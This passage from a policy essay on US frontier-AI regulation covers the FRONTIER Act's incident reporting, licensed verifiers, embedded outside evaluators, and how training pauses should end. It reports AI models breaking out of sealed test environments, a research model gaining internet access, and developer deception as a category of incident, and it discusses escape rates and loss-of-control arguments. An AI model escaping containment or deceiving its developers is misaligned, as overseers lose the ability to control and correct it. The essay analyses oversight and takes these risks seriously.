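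The value of incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. The FRONTIER Act lists unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The July break-in would probably count as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the phrase. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. California's claim that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents shows how much the definition could affect what companies report.

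Regulators also need usage data to work out how often incidents occur. Eighty incidents in 8,000 test runs would be a rate of 1 per cent, while eighty in 8 million would be one in 100,000. Under the drone proposal, operators would report their flight hours as well as their accidents, so the FAA could calculate a rate. The FRONTIER Act does not list model usage among the required contents of an incident report, but the new Commerce official could require it by regulation.

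Audits can find what companies don't report. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require them nationally, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that views the bill favourably, explains that these audits would check only whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company could therefore pass by following a weak plan. Only the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their plans were good enough.

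The verifier would have to ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If that test were applied literally, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $50 billion. Many people would refuse that gamble. European governments deadlocked over a much smaller version of the question when they had to decide how many butterflies a maize field could be allowed to harm.

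Companies would choose their verifiers, as they choose financial auditors. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by licensing verifiers. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. It could also lose it if advances in technology made its methods obsolete, a possibility few rules provide for.

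Two AI companies have already given outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but may require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations working inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

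Resident assessors can see failures that a company would never think to report. But the companies invited them and set the terms. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, independent of the Department of Transportation, but no comparable law protects the assessors' access if a report embarrasses the company.

### How a pause should end

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to some training of models meant for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold until smaller experiments had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that the company had not said when that run would resume. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained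 limited internet access.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called this an aspiration and offered only initial guidelines. The company ended the pause three days later, after judging for itself that it was ready.

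Congress renews the ban on embryo-editing applications every year without having to find that the danger persists. A legal pause on AI could instead require such a finding for each renewal. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. Each order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it.

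The conditions for ending a pause should be testable. Suppose a pause would end once models escaped from a sealed test environment in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. As a rough rule, evaluators would need about 3,000 attempts without an escape to show this with reasonable confidence. They would also need to vary the attempts, since repeating one easy test 3,000 times would prove little. An outside body should check the result.

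Someone also has to produce new evidence during a pause, which the embryo rider prevents clinics from doing. AI developers can learn from small models while large runs are on hold, and OpenAI moved safety research into its more secure systems first. If a pause stopped this work too, it would be harder to end the pause based on evidence.

The FRONTIER Act's orders could expire too soon. If Commerce were short of staff and missed the 90-day deadline, the restriction would lapse even if the model were still dangerous. Allowing Commerce one short extension, provided it published the reason for the delay, would reduce that risk without letting officials postpone a decision for decades. The orders would apply to particular models, and the bill would make them the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. So Congress would probably have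 to pass another law to pause the whole industry on those grounds.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock would postpone most of these choices. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort preparing to regulate. They assume that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, that it will eventually need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build.

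Their list includes reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security for model weights and salaries high enough to attract experts. They also favour rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. They accept that much of the spending might be wasted, but think a 5 per cent chance of improving such a large transition would justify it. Britain already gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

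The drone and embryo cases support preparation, especially granting legal powers before they are needed. Congress gave the FAA its exemption power four years before there was a general drone rule, and Parliament gave ministers the power to make an exception for mitochondrial disease seven years before they used it. Expertise alone achieved less in the supersonic case, where the FAA had plenty of aviation engineers throughout the ban but no duty to reconsider it.

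Critics fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Because of this concern, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list, which would leave even a well-informed agency able to do little at short notice. The FRONTIER Act carries the opposite risk because it grants such powers while the institution is still new. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for this.

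The bill's timetable also looks optimistic. The new office would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations. Most of the Interior Department's rules after 1976 took longer than that to issue, even counting only from when they were proposed. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the office had licensed one able to take on a client. If the licensing rules were late, this requirement would be delayed too, and in the meantime the bill would stop states from imposing new audit requirements.

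A law that no regulator can update seems worse. Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Anthropic had argued when it endorsed SB 53 that regulators should be able to update rules as AI changes, and had called the 10^26 threshold only "an acceptable starting point".

### If the first failure is the catastrophe

Incident reports, staged releases and reviews depend on society surviving its early mistakes and learning from them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a system too weak to escape human control can't show how a stronger one would behave, and that people may not get a second attempt. If they are right, years of harmless incidents would make people wrongly confident that stronger systems are safe.

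One reply is that warning signs usually precede large failures, but how much this helps depends on how often they do. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of models has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and that developers prevent every catastrophe they are warned about.

| Share of catastrophes that give a usable warning | Chance of at least one in ten generations |
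|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Half | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 5% |

Learning from small failures is therefore very useful even if it is unreliable, but it might still leave a risk that no regulator would accept from an airliner. In 2026, OpenAI's staff found failures in limited use and corrected them, which suggests that developers do get warnings. But the company's earlier tests had missed those failures, so some warnings may not come in time.

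Developers can also deliberately look for the worst case, as biologists did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The Hugging Face break-in weakens this reply, because it happened during a supposedly sealed test of dangerous abilities.

Winter and Bullock answer a more general argument for precaution: that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as human extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the benefits could be just as large, and that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states kept developing AI. The first reply shows that infinite values can't settle the question, since a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss counts as much as a one-in-ten chance, but it does not show that the danger is small. The second does not apply to a halt that every major country joined, although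 Winter and Bullock thought in April that such a treaty had no realistic chance in the near future.

A regulator could instead let companies release models first and report problems later where a failure would be limited, and require approval beforehand where a single failure could be catastrophic. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, so if approval required that much rigour, no developer might be able to obtain it. That would amount to a freeze on the most capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome a freeze, while Winter and Bullock think governments do not yet know enough to impose one.
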